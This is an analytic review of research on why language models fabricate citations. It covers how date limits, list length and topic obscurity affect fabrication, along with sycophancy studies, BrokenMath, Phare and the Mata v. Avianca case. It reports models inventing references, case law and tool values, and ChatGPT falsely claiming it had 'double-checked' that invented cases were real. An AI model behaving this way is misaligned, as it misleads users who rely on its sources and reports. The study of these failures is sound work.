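| Gave references in all answers but one | Google Gemini |
| Never gave references | ChatGPT-5, DeepSeek DeepThink, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 |

When asked for references, all nine models gave them, and six gave significantly more than they had before. The unrequested references in this study weren't necessarily fabricated, since at least one model, Perplexity, searches the web. But the results contradict Naser's broader claim that no model cites sources without being asked.

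Naser's conclusion that fabrication is "induced, not intrinsic" is true in a limited sense. A model that gives no references can't fabricate one, and telling it to give none evidently works. But the phrase suggests that the prompt alone is responsible, and the prompt's effect depends heavily on the model. The same prompt sentence raised fabrication in Naboulsi's post-trained models and lowered it in three base models.

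Neither experiment covers the most ordinary case, in which a user asks a general question without mentioning sources and the model answers from memory. Naser forbade citations in one condition and demanded at least eight papers in the other. Naboulsi's neutral prompt is closer, but most of the questions already pointed towards a work. Running Naser's control without the ban on citations would fill the gap with little extra work.

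### Which models the result covers

Naboulsi tested models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial ones. The three original families also have much in common, since two start from versions of Llama 3.1 and use the same post-training recipe. All the models answered without search. Naboulsi did the hand labelling alone.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the only commercial model that Naboulsi tried, gave a different result in an exploratory pilot. Both requests raised fabrication, but the length prompt multiplied its odds by 6.25 compared with the neutral prompt, and the citation prompt by only 2.79. Because of this result, Naboulsi decided before the main analysis to reject the claim of an effect specific to citations if the length prompt produced at least 5 points more fabrication than the citation prompt. In the open models, the citation prompt produced clearly more fabrication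 than the length prompt. A pilot with one small model can't show how commercial models behave in general, but it is a reason not to assume that the 28-point gap would appear in them.

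## The effect of asking for recent, numerous or specialised sources

Requests for sources usually come with conditions. A student may have to cite work from the last five years, an author may want thirty references for a literature review, and a clinician may need evidence on one treatment for one disorder. Naboulsi's citation prompt asked for at least two references and little else, but other researchers have tested date limits, longer lists and narrower subjects. Date limits have the largest and best-documented effect. Results for long lists and specialised subjects are mixed and depend partly on the model.

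### Recent sources

The clearest evidence comes from *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, in which the same models answered the same 144 questions with and without a limit on publication dates. The questions cover six areas, from medicine to the humanities. Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two small open models answered closed-book, each time writing a paragraph and a reference list. The researchers used five prompts:

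- The plain prompt asked for exactly five references.
- The dated prompt also gave a range of publication years. Every range ended in 2025, and the median length was five years.
- The survey prompt asked for a summary of related work in three or four categories, with eight references.
- The non-disclosure prompt told the model not to claim access to documents from its training, a rule that some commercial writing assistants have. It asked for five references.
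- The combined prompt imposed all three conditions and asked for eight references.

The models produced 17,443 references. The table gives the share that the checking program matched to a real work.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 38.1% | 23.5% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Dated | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Survey | 47.5% | 20.3% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
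| Non-disclosure | 34.9% | 17.5% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| Combined | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Under the dated prompt, GPT-4o gave 720 references, and the program could verify only about 14 of them. For all four models, the drop in verified references is too large to be due to chance.

The program left about half of the unverified references unresolved, and not all of these are fabricated. The share it labelled fabricated rose from 16% to 35% for Claude and from 28% to 45% for GPT-4o. If the unresolved references were real or fabricated in the same proportions as in the researchers' hand check, the fabricated share rose from about 37% to 59% for Claude and from 50% to 69% for GPT-4o.

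The models nearly always obeyed the date limit. At most 2.6% of any model's references fell outside the range, so checking only the years would have revealed almost no errors. This may be partly because the year came after the title, authors and venue in each reference, so the model only had to add a number within the range. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests that models seldom recall the year as a fact about a particular paper. In its tests, models got titles right more often for highly cited papers, but their accuracy on years barely varied with citation count.

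False dates on real older papers can't explain the rise in fabricated references, although a model could also meet the limit that way. The program's scoring formula gives a reference with the right title and authors at least 0.80 whatever its year, so the program would classify it as unresolved at worst.

Every date range in the experiment ended in 2025, so the results can't show whether recent dates caused the problem or whether any narrow range would have done the same. A request for papers from 1990 to 1995 would have helped to separate the two explanations.

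Naser compared two requests for at least eight papers on each topic, one for "the most important and influential papers" and one for "the most significant recent advances (2020–2025)". Under the strict scoring rule, 55.0% of references counted as hallucinated for the first request and 74.1% for the second. The rate was higher for recent work in all ten models, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

Both rates are well above the study's overall 41.7%, which seems to include references picked from supplied lists. Naser describes the effect as small to medium based on Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, and those references seem to have lowered its value. The reported χ² of 917.6 and V of 0.115 imply 917.6 / 0.115² ≈ 69,400 references, nearly the whole collection. For two groups of similar size with rates of 55.0% and 74.1%, V would be about 0.20.

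The size of the gap is uncertain. Naser doesn't report results for the two requests under the looser cut-off, which would lower both rates and might narrow the difference. On the other hand, the "seminal" request had no date limit, so models could answer it with recent papers too. For a topic such as chain-of-thought reasoning in language models, nearly all the literature dates from after 2020, so both requests cover much the same papers.

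The prompts in *GhostCite* didn't ask for recent work, but the share of invalid references still rose with the publication year the model gave. It was 27.6% for references dated 2000 and 98.8% for those dated 2025. The 13 models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so their training data could have contained few, if any, papers from 2025.

This pattern is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the date on an invented reference is also invented. Any model that knew no papers from 2025 would have a fabrication rate close to 100% for that year, even if it rarely used the date. In Naser's data, which cover other fields and include the supplied lists, hallucinated references were only slightly newer than confirmed ones, with an average age of 10.5 years compared with 11.7.

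Recent papers are harder for models to cite correctly, even with web search. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, the three models with web search were 27.7 percentage points less accurate on BibTeX fields for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for the most-cited papers of 2010 to 2022. The test measured errors in the details of real papers rather than invented references. Most of the recent papers also had no citations yet, so they were obscure as well as new.

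GPT-5's results suggest that the age of the training data isn't the only reason accuracy drops for recent papers. Its accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 to 34.6% for 2026, even though both years came after its October 2024 knowledge cutoff. The researchers think that search engines had indexed fewer of the newest papers.

### Longer lists and broader requests

The survey prompt raised Claude Sonnet's verified share from 38.1% to 47.5% and lowered the shares of both open models. GPT-4o's share fell slightly, possibly by chance. Multiplying these shares by the length of the lists gives the average number of references of each kind in an answer.

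| Model | Verified, plain prompt | Verified, survey prompt | Fabricated, plain prompt | Fabricated, survey prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

When asked for three more references, Claude supplied about two more that the program could verify. Llama supplied no more verifiable references than before, and Qwen supplied fewer, so the extra references weren't simply added to the list the plain prompt would have produced. The number of fabricated references rose for every model, including Claude, whose fabrication rate hardly changed.

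Claude's improvement disappeared under the combined prompt, where its verified share was 10.6%, about the same as with the date limit alone. A broad request may help a model that can correctly cite many relevant papers, but a date limit excludes most of them. By itself, the non-disclosure instruction had no clear effect on Claude or Qwen and lowered the verified share by 6 points for GPT-4o and 2 for Llama. It also led models, especially Llama, to leave out more DOIs, which made their references harder to check.

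The survey prompt changed both the number of references and the kind of answer, so it can't isolate the effect of number. *GhostCite* varied only the number, asking for 10, 20 or 30 references. Averaged over the 13 models, the invalid share was about 53% for lists of 10 and 20 and 54% for lists of 30. Between 10 and 30, it fell by two or three percentage points for DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the four best models. GPT-5 was the main exception, with a rate of 44% for 10 references, 60% for 20 and 57% for 30.

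Chen and colleagues gave nine open models 50 computer science topics and asked for 5, 10 or 15 references on each. All nine models got a smaller share of titles right each time the requested list grew.

| Model | 5 references | 10 references | 15 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 43.4% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, assistant version | 55.2% | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 52.7% | 42.5% | 34.1% |
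| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen2.5-14B | 22.0% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues found that the first two references in a list were the most reliable, and that the error rate rose sharply at the third and then levelled off. The first two make up 40% of a list of five but only 20% of a list of ten, the shortest length in *GhostCite*. If they were 30 percentage points more reliable than the rest, going from 5 references to 15 would lower accuracy by 8 points, while going from 10 to 30 would lower it by only 4.

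A single drop in accuracy after the first two titles can't explain the whole decline, though. If that were the only cause, Qwen3-30B would have to get the first two titles right 102% of the time for its accuracy to fall from 55.2% to 34.4%. Either accuracy keeps falling further down the list, or asking for more references makes even the early ones worse.

The studies also tested different models. Chen and colleagues used models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while *GhostCite* included several of the leading models of 2025. This difference and the survey results suggest that asking for longer lists raises the fabrication rate mainly in models that can recall few papers on the subject. For most stronger models the rate stays about the same, so the number of fabricated references still grows with the length of the list.

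Citation style made no measurable difference in Chen and colleagues' study, but the test was weak because the models never had to write a reference in the requested style. They put the title, authors, venue, year and DOI into separate fields of a fixed data format.

### Specialised subjects

In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews, preferably citing work from the previous ten years. They chose three mental disorders that researchers have studied to different degrees: major depression, binge eating disorder, and body dysmorphic disorder, in which people become preoccupied with perceived flaws in their appearance. For each disorder, they asked for a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments. The table shows how many references GPT-4o fabricated.

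| Disorder | General review | Specialised review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |
| All three | 17 of 102 (17%) | 18 of 74 (24%) | 35 of 176 (20%) |

GPT-4o invented far fewer references on depression than on either of the less-studied disorders, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance if each reference were an independent draw (*p* = 0.001). The effect of asking for a specialised review is much less certain, because the overall difference between 17% and 24% could easily be chance (*p* = 0.21). The specialised review had a significantly higher fabrication rate only for binge eating disorder, and it had a lower rate for body dysmorphic disorder.

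Even the statistically significant results are less certain than they appear. Linardon and colleagues' tests treat references as independent, but each rate for a general or specialised review comes from a single answer, and references in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. A second run of the same six prompts might have given noticeably different rates, particularly for the specialised review with only 17 references.

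Earlier studies also disagree about specialised requests. Naser reports that Buchanan and colleagues found GPT-3.5's economics references became less reliable as the prompts became more specialised. Linardon and colleagues describe a small test of Google's Bard by McGowan and colleagues that suggests the opposite. On a broad question about schizophrenia, none of Bard's 10 references was accurate. On a narrower question about detecting suicidal behaviour through language, all five references had the titles of real papers but the wrong authors.

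The subject makes a large difference, even within one discipline. Across Chen and colleagues' 50 topics, the share of titles that Qwen2.5-32B got right ranged from almost none to more than 90%. Tripling the number of references requested lowered the same model's share of correct titles by less than 6 percentage points. A specialised topic can still have a large, well-known literature, so the narrowness of a request may matter less than how much text on the topic was in the model's training data.

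### What scarce training data explains

Most of these patterns follow if models mainly recall works that appeared often in their training data. A recent paper has had less time to collect citations and discussion, and one published after the training data ends can't appear there. There are fewer papers to recall about a little-studied disorder. In a long list, the best-known works tend to come first, and a model that can recall many papers on the subject runs out later.

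The real references that models give lean heavily towards highly cited papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 suggested references for passages from 166 machine-learning papers. Between 64% and 68% of the suggestions were real, and the median citation count of these real references was 1,326 higher than that of the works the papers cited.

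Scarcity in the training data is also consistent with the low rate of invented references in language processing and AI, where much of the literature is recent but easy to find online. A paper's age alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model knows it. If scarcity is the cause, papers from a given year should become easier to recall as developers train models on later data, which might explain part of the improvement between generations of models. Topaz and colleagues note that the newer models in their study may have done better partly because they were trained on later data, but the study can't separate this effect from an increase in general ability.

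Scarcity of research doesn't explain every result. Of Linardon and colleagues' six subjects, digital treatment of body dysmorphic disorder had the least research behind it. More than 100 trials had tested digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder, and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. Yet GPT-4o invented a smaller share of references in the review of digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder than in the general review of the same disorder. It gave only 17 of the 20 references requested for the digital review, which may have reduced the number it invented. Scarcity also doesn't explain GPT-5's jump between lists of 10 and 20 references, or why Qwen 2.5 14B gave fewer real references when asked for more.

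It also doesn't explain why models fill the list at all. Under the dated prompt, GPT-4o had information about almost no qualifying papers, but it still supplied an average of five references per question, the number requested.

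## Sycophancy: users who assert, insist or ask for confirmation

Many fabricated references don't count as sycophancy under a careful definition, though they are commonly attributed to it because the model supplies sources that the user wants. Someone who asks for five references hasn't expressed a belief that the model could agree with, and a model that accepts a false claim may have had no better information.

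### A strict definition

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, define sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's claim even though it contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give. Suppose a user writes "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and asks what 18 − 12 is. A model that answers 5 is being sycophantic only if it answers 6 when nobody offers an opinion. Write *c* for the user's claim, *t* for the truth, *y* for the model's answer, and *n* for its answer to a neutral version of the question. Agreement is sycophantic when

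*y* = *c*, *c* ≠ *t* and *n* = *t*

Vennemeyer and colleagues leave out any question that the model can't answer correctly under a neutral prompt, because a test that included such questions would count ignorance as sycophancy.

The same test works for references. Suppose a user says that Williamson published "Education governance and datafication" in 2021, and the model summarises this nonexistent article. Whether the summary is sycophantic depends on how the model answers when asked neutrally, more than once, whether the article exists.

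| Answer to the neutral question | What the summary is |
|---|---|
| The article doesn't exist | Sycophantic agreement |
| The article exists | An ordinary error |
| Sometimes one, sometimes the other | A guess that the user's claim may have tipped |

A request for five references on education policy doesn't fit any of these rows, because the user has claimed nothing about a particular work and the model is following an instruction. Some definitions of sycophancy also include giving users what they want. Under those definitions, an invented reference counts if the model would have admitted to knowing none under less pressure. GPT-4's false quotations from court opinions might qualify, because GPT-4 nearly always declined to quote until the prompt included worked examples. But nobody in that experiment expressed a belief, and the examples may only have shown the model what kind of answer to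 produce.

Many requests imply a claim without stating it. When asked directly, GPT-OSS 20B rarely said that things Jung and Gonen had made up existed, but it usually gave a location for them when the user only implied that they existed. Most of those locations contradicted the model's answer to a neutral question, as the strict definition of sycophancy requires.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that models represent sycophantic and genuine agreement differently. Each layer of a model represents the text as a long list of numbers. To find a direction for each behaviour, the researchers averaged these lists over examples of it and subtracted the average over other examples. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers (a cosine similarity of about 0.99) but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). Adding the sycophantic direction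 to the model's internal state made it accept more false claims, with little effect on how often it accepted true ones. The claims were easy sums and simple facts, such as which country a city is in. A model may have no comparable distinction for an obscure article it has never encountered.

### Giving way when unsure

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how much a model's uncertainty affects its willingness to change an answer. They put multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business to seven models, asking each question 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4. They then calculated the entropy of the answers:

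H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of tries in which the model chose answer *a*. If it always chose the same answer, H is 0, and the researchers call the model certain. If it split evenly between two answers, H is 1.

Next they gave each model a four-option version of the question and let it choose one. They then suggested a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to decide between its original answer and the new one. The table shows how often the seven models switched on average.

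| Questions | All | Model certain | Model unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that existing tests overestimate sycophancy because they count every switch, even when the model was unsure of its first answer. In their own data the overestimate is only two or three percentage points on average, since the models were certain about most questions, but it could be much larger where models are less often certain. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7.0% of the economics questions it was certain about and 77.2% of the others. If it had been unsure about nine questions in ten, its overall rate would have been about 70%, with nearly all the switches on questions it was unsure about. Questions about obscure references are probably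 closer to that case than to the economics questions.

Switching under certainty isn't necessarily "pure sycophancy", as the researchers call it. A model can give the same wrong answer 100 times, so certainty doesn't show that its answer was correct. The follow-up in the main experiment told the model to consider an alternative and re-evaluate the question, without expressing anyone's opinion. Some models may have switched because people seldom ask for a second look at a correct answer.

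### *Mata v. Avianca*

The best-known case of a user asking a chatbot to confirm references it had invented comes from a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, an international treaty. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He couldn't search federal cases in his firm's legal database, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine".

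In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel set out the prompts in order. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the defendant's bankruptcy paused the time limit. ChatGPT answered that this depended on the country where the lawsuit was filed, then that bankruptcy did pause the limit, and cited no cases. Schwartz then asked it to "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

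Schwartz's lawyers, Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger (2023), add in *Memorandum of Law* that ChatGPT introduced the first batch by saying several US courts had ruled this way. When Schwartz asked for specific support, it answered "Certainly!" and supplied what it called a brief excerpt from the opinion.

One invented case was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Its docket number and its page in the official reports belonged to other cases. The opinion begins as a widow's claim over a man's death and becomes a claim by a different man whom an airline had refused to let board. It also cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* as a 2008 appeals court decision. The real *Zicherman* is a 1996 Supreme Court decision that doesn't discuss the bankruptcy rule Schwartz needed.

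Schwartz cited the cases in a filing of 1 March 2023. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers said they couldn't find them, and in April the court ordered copies. Schwartz asked ChatGPT for six of the opinions, and his colleague Peter LoDuca filed the excerpts it produced.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". It answered that the cases were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (Willison, 2023) quotes one reply in which ChatGPT apologised for the earlier confusion and said it had found, "upon double-checking", that *Varghese* "does indeed exist". As Willison points out, ChatGPT couldn't double-check anything. It was continuing a conversation, and "yes, I double-checked" is a common reply to that kind of question.

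It's unclear whether the reassurance misled anyone, because Schwartz gave two accounts of it. In May, he swore in *Affidavit* (Schwartz, 2023) that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggests that he asked before relying on the cases. But in his declaration of 6 June, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* reproduces at length, he said he asked after a court order of 4 May. By then, he said, he "highly suspected" that *Varghese* wasn't real, and the answer confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable. Yet in a brief filed the same day as the declaration, his lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had "even assured him the cases were real".

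Castel called the explanations "shifting and contradictory" and counted them as evidence of bad faith. Schwartz had also admitted that he looked for the full *Varghese* opinion and couldn't find it. The court fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and told them to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

ChatGPT's reassurance wasn't sycophancy by the strict definition, though accounts of the episode often describe it as a chatbot telling a lawyer what he wanted to hear. Schwartz asked whether the case was real without claiming that it was, and the other question, if anything, suggested that the answer was "fake". In his second version of events, ChatGPT contradicted what he privately believed.

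ChatGPT would probably have given the same answer to anyone. Schwartz did his original research before GPT-4 came out, so he was using GPT-3.5. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether invented cases existed, with no earlier conversation and no opinion from a user, it said that most of them did. Schwartz's conversation may have made a false "yes" even more likely, because it already contained pages of text that treated *Varghese* as real.

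The earlier requests for cases are closer to sycophancy, because they presupposed that courts had ruled a certain way and the first prompt had told ChatGPT which side to take. Applying the strict definition would require knowing how ChatGPT answered when someone asked whether any court had ruled on the point, but the court's findings record no such question. The exchange does show that ChatGPT invented no cases until Schwartz asked for some, and that asking it to confirm that the cases were real was worthless as a check.

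On 27 May, Willison tried to reproduce the long excerpts by asking GPT-3.5 for a complete summary of *Varghese*. The same prompt sometimes produced a realistic summary and sometimes an apology for not finding the case. OpenAI may have changed the model since February, but Guo and colleagues would class mixed answers to the same prompt as uncertainty. The mixed answers also suggest that chance or a small change in wording could determine whether a user received an invented opinion or a refusal.

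When a user says that a reference is fake, the model may agree. ChatGPT apologised, for example, when Hickman and a co-author told it that two papers it had cited didn't exist. The papers were indeed fake, but the apology doesn't show that ChatGPT could tell. A better test would challenge genuine references as well as invented ones. If the model withdraws both equally often, it is only deferring to the user, but withdrawing mainly the invented ones would show that it has some information about which are fake.

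### Requests to prove something false

Asking a model to prove a false theorem is similar to Schwartz's request for supporting cases, except that it is easier to establish that the proof can't exist. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *BrokenMath*, asked eleven models to prove such theorems. They took problems from high-school competitions held in 2025 and had GPT-5-mini turn each one into a plausible but false statement. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then refined or rejected the results, leaving 501 problems.

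Petrov and colleagues call an answer sycophantic if the model misses the flaw and produces a "proof". GPT-5 gave such answers least often, on 28.5% of the problems, and DeepSeek V3.1 most often, on 70.1%.

Some of those failures must come from lack of ability. On the problems that required a written proof, every model did worse when it couldn't solve the original, correct version.

| Model | False proofs, original solved | False proofs, original unsolved |
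|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Grok 4 | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 57.3% | 70.5% |

Petrov and colleagues argue that the behaviour is sycophantic even so, because Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, could disprove the vast majority of the false statements when asked to. But asking a model to disprove a statement tells it that the statement is false, so a fairer test of what it knew would be to ask whether the statement is true. Until someone runs that test, the rates for solved problems are the best approximation to sycophancy in the strict sense, and they are still substantial.

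When a model accepts a false theorem or invents a reference, it produces something that doesn't exist because the user asked for it. If one general tendency to comply caused both, the same models should do badly at each. Four models appear in both *BrokenMath* and *GhostCite*.

| Model | Invalid references in *GhostCite*, without search | False proofs in *BrokenMath*, all problems |
|---|---|---|
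| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.7% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 37.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.3% | 39.6% |

DeepSeek did best in one test and by far the worst in the other. Four models are too few to measure a correlation, and the other three rank in the same order in both columns. Still, DeepSeek's low rate of invalid references evidently doesn't come from a habit of questioning what users ask for, and more likely reflects how many real papers the model can recall.

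### Confident users and short answers

In *Phare* (2025), Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues at Giskard, an AI testing company, examined whether models are less likely to correct a false claim when the user sounds sure of it. They gave 17 models false or controversial claims, including conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and medical misconceptions, in English, French and Spanish. Each claim came in three tones. An unsure user asked whether it could be true, a confident one said that many people seemed to agree with it, and a very confident one professed a firm belief in it. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each answer rejected the claim or at least expressed doubt.

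Ten of the 17 models corrected significantly fewer claims when the user sounded confident, with drops of up to 15%. The other seven showed no significant effect. Each model saw the same claims in every tone, so missing information alone can't explain the drop. Uncertainty might explain it, since a model with no firm answer could treat the user's confidence as evidence. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many of the models had the correct information but deferred to the user.

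*Phare* separately tested the effect of asking for short answers. The researchers wrote questions about false stories, many from satirical websites, and changed only the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. When the instructions asked for brevity, 11 of the 17 models resisted misinformation significantly less well, by up to 20%.

The users in that test were no more insistent when the instructions asked for brevity, so the drop isn't sycophancy. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves too little room to explain why a premise is false. An instruction about format can have as much effect as a confident user. Similarly, GPT-5.2 more often described images that were missing when it had to answer in a strict format.

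One of the questions was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. In the published sample response, a model gave Italy as the answer and attributed the story to "reports from Le Monde and other news outlets". The question was phrased as if the plan were real, but it didn't include a request for a source.

*Phare* also includes a test that involves no false belief. The researchers asked models to operate software tools but left out a detail that the tool required. The models tended to make up the missing value instead of withholding the request. Requiring a DOI in a reference affects a model in much the same way.

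Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, report a much larger effect of user opinions. They asked seven small models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by an incorrect user opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%).

Those figures aren't rates of sycophancy in the strict sense. The researchers didn't exclude questions the models got wrong anyway, and a model choosing at random among four options would agree with the user 25% of the time. In addition, three of the seven models (OPT 6.7B, Falcon 7B and Pythia 6.9B) are base models. Text that says "the right answer is B" often continues with B, so a base model may repeat the letter without having been trained to satisfy users.

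Claims of expertise made little difference in Wang and colleagues' study. Each model's agreement rate varied by no more than 4.4% whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that models generally switched more often when the suggestion came from an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Their prompt presented the expert as a third party who had just reviewed the question, and they compared it with one that gave the user's own opinion and one that gave no opinion. Wang and colleagues' users all stated an opinion and differed only in how they described themselves. A model may therefore respond to an expert's judgement of a specific question but ignore a user's claim to expertise, although Wang and colleagues also tested smaller and mostly older models.

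Wording had a clearer effect in Wang and colleagues' study, where "I believe" produced more agreement than "They believe" in all the models. This is a reason to ask about a doubtful reference without first saying what one thinks of it. In *Mata*, however, even a neutral question received a false answer.

### Claims that come with a citation

Users sometimes support a claim with a source, which may have been invented in an earlier conversation. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested the effect of citing sources by pairing true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. They used about 110,000 claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and also presented each claim without a citation for comparison. Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each answer was a hallucination by comparing it with the known truth.

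Errors increased most when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim rather than a false one.

| Model | Change in errors on true claims (percentage points) | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 | Fewer |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +19.6 | Fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 | More |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 | More |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 | More |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 | No clear change |

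The paper says every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations, but its figures contradict this. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24% of those claims and on 42% of false claims with no citation. DeepSeek's rates were 16% and 19%, respectively.

A model that denies a true claim is contradicting the citation that supports it, not deferring to it. Khurana and colleagues nevertheless describe these errors as a failure of reasoning "under authority pressure".

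A simpler explanation is that a citation may make some models more doubtful of whatever claim it accompanies. They would then reject more false claims, which looks like extra care, and more true claims, which looks like a hallucination. This fits the table, where the three models with the largest increases in errors on true claims also made fewer errors on false ones. Khurana and colleagues similarly suggest that a citation may prompt some models to scrutinise false claims more closely, but they didn't test either explanation. In the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, errors rose on both kinds of claim, so extra doubt can't account for those results.

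Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models. In GPT-5.4 mini, they increased errors by 15.6 points, compared with 19.6 for fabricated citations, so the model was reacting mainly to the presence of a citation.

Some of the apparent errors may have been reasonable. About half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. The general-knowledge claims came from Wikipedia, and even their "real" citations belonged to unrelated papers. A model that objects when an everyday fact is credited to a law journal is right about the source, but the judge could give only one label and may have recorded the objection as a denial of the fact. Error rates on true claims with fabricated citations were highest for general knowledge, at about 77% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 78% for Llama. Claims about law, where citations are a normal part of the sentence, showed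 the smallest effects.

A fabricated citation to an obscure journal had about the same effect as one to a leading journal, and the region suggested by the author's surname made no meaningful difference. The position of the citation mattered more. Opening the sentence with "According to" and the source was the riskiest or second-riskiest format in five of the seven models, and giving only an author and a year was the safest in six.

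## Why models invent a source instead of declining

Most chat models rarely decline when they can't recall a suitable source. Researchers have three main explanations: the model lacks the knowledge and fills the gap with something similar, training has rewarded answers that look supported, or the model is following an instruction to supply sources. All three may be true, but they suggest different remedies. A knowledge gap calls for better recall or search, and a misplaced reward calls for different training. If the model is following an instruction, changing the request may be enough.

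### A gap in knowledge

On this view, a model that hasn't firmly stored the details of a work fills the gap with tokens from similar works. This can happen even if nothing in training favoured invention. Fabrication should then be more common for references that are harder to recall, and should decline as models store more.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* tests whether fabrication is linked to recall, using citation counts as a rough measure of how often a work appears in training data. GPT-4.1 suggested five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, and a person looked up all 100 in Google Scholar. Fifteen references were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but had errors, and 17 were invented.

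For the real papers, the study scored how closely each reference matched the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. The score correlated strongly with the logarithm of the citation count (*r* = 0.75), rising by about 0.2 with each tenfold increase in citations. On a fitted curve, the midpoint between poor and near-perfect recall was at about 90 citations. Near-perfect references began to cluster at about 1,250 citations, but higher counts didn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-4.1 got the year and venue wrong for the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, even though that paper has more than 12,000 citations.

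A paper's fame can even cause citation errors. GPT-4.1 credited Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which they did not write. They wrote "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other people have written reviews of the subject. The study suggests that the model blended these works because their titles are so similar.

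The correlation shows that models recall the details of famous papers better. It doesn't show that they invent fewer works where famous papers exist, because an invented paper has no citation count. The study also split all 100 references at the median citation count and gave 2 points for a correct reference, 1 for a flawed one and 0 for an invented one. The more-cited half averaged 1.25 points and the other half 0.73. Those averages imply that at least 14 of the 17 invented references were in the less-cited half, presumably because the study treated them as having no citations. If all 17 were, the real papers in that half averaged 1.09, much closer to the more-cited half's 1.25. Tests that start from known works are better evidence of whether models invent more when a work is obscure. In Naboulsi's experiment, post-trained models fabricated more often when asked about an obscure work.

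A gap in knowledge explains why a reference is wrong, but not why the model gives one at all. GPT-4.1 was instructed to leave blank any field it was unsure of. One invented reference has no volume or page numbers, so the model may have followed that instruction, but it still supplied authors, a title, a journal and a year. It was also instructed to return structured data with no explanation, which left little room to say that it had no paper to cite.

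### Facts that appear only once

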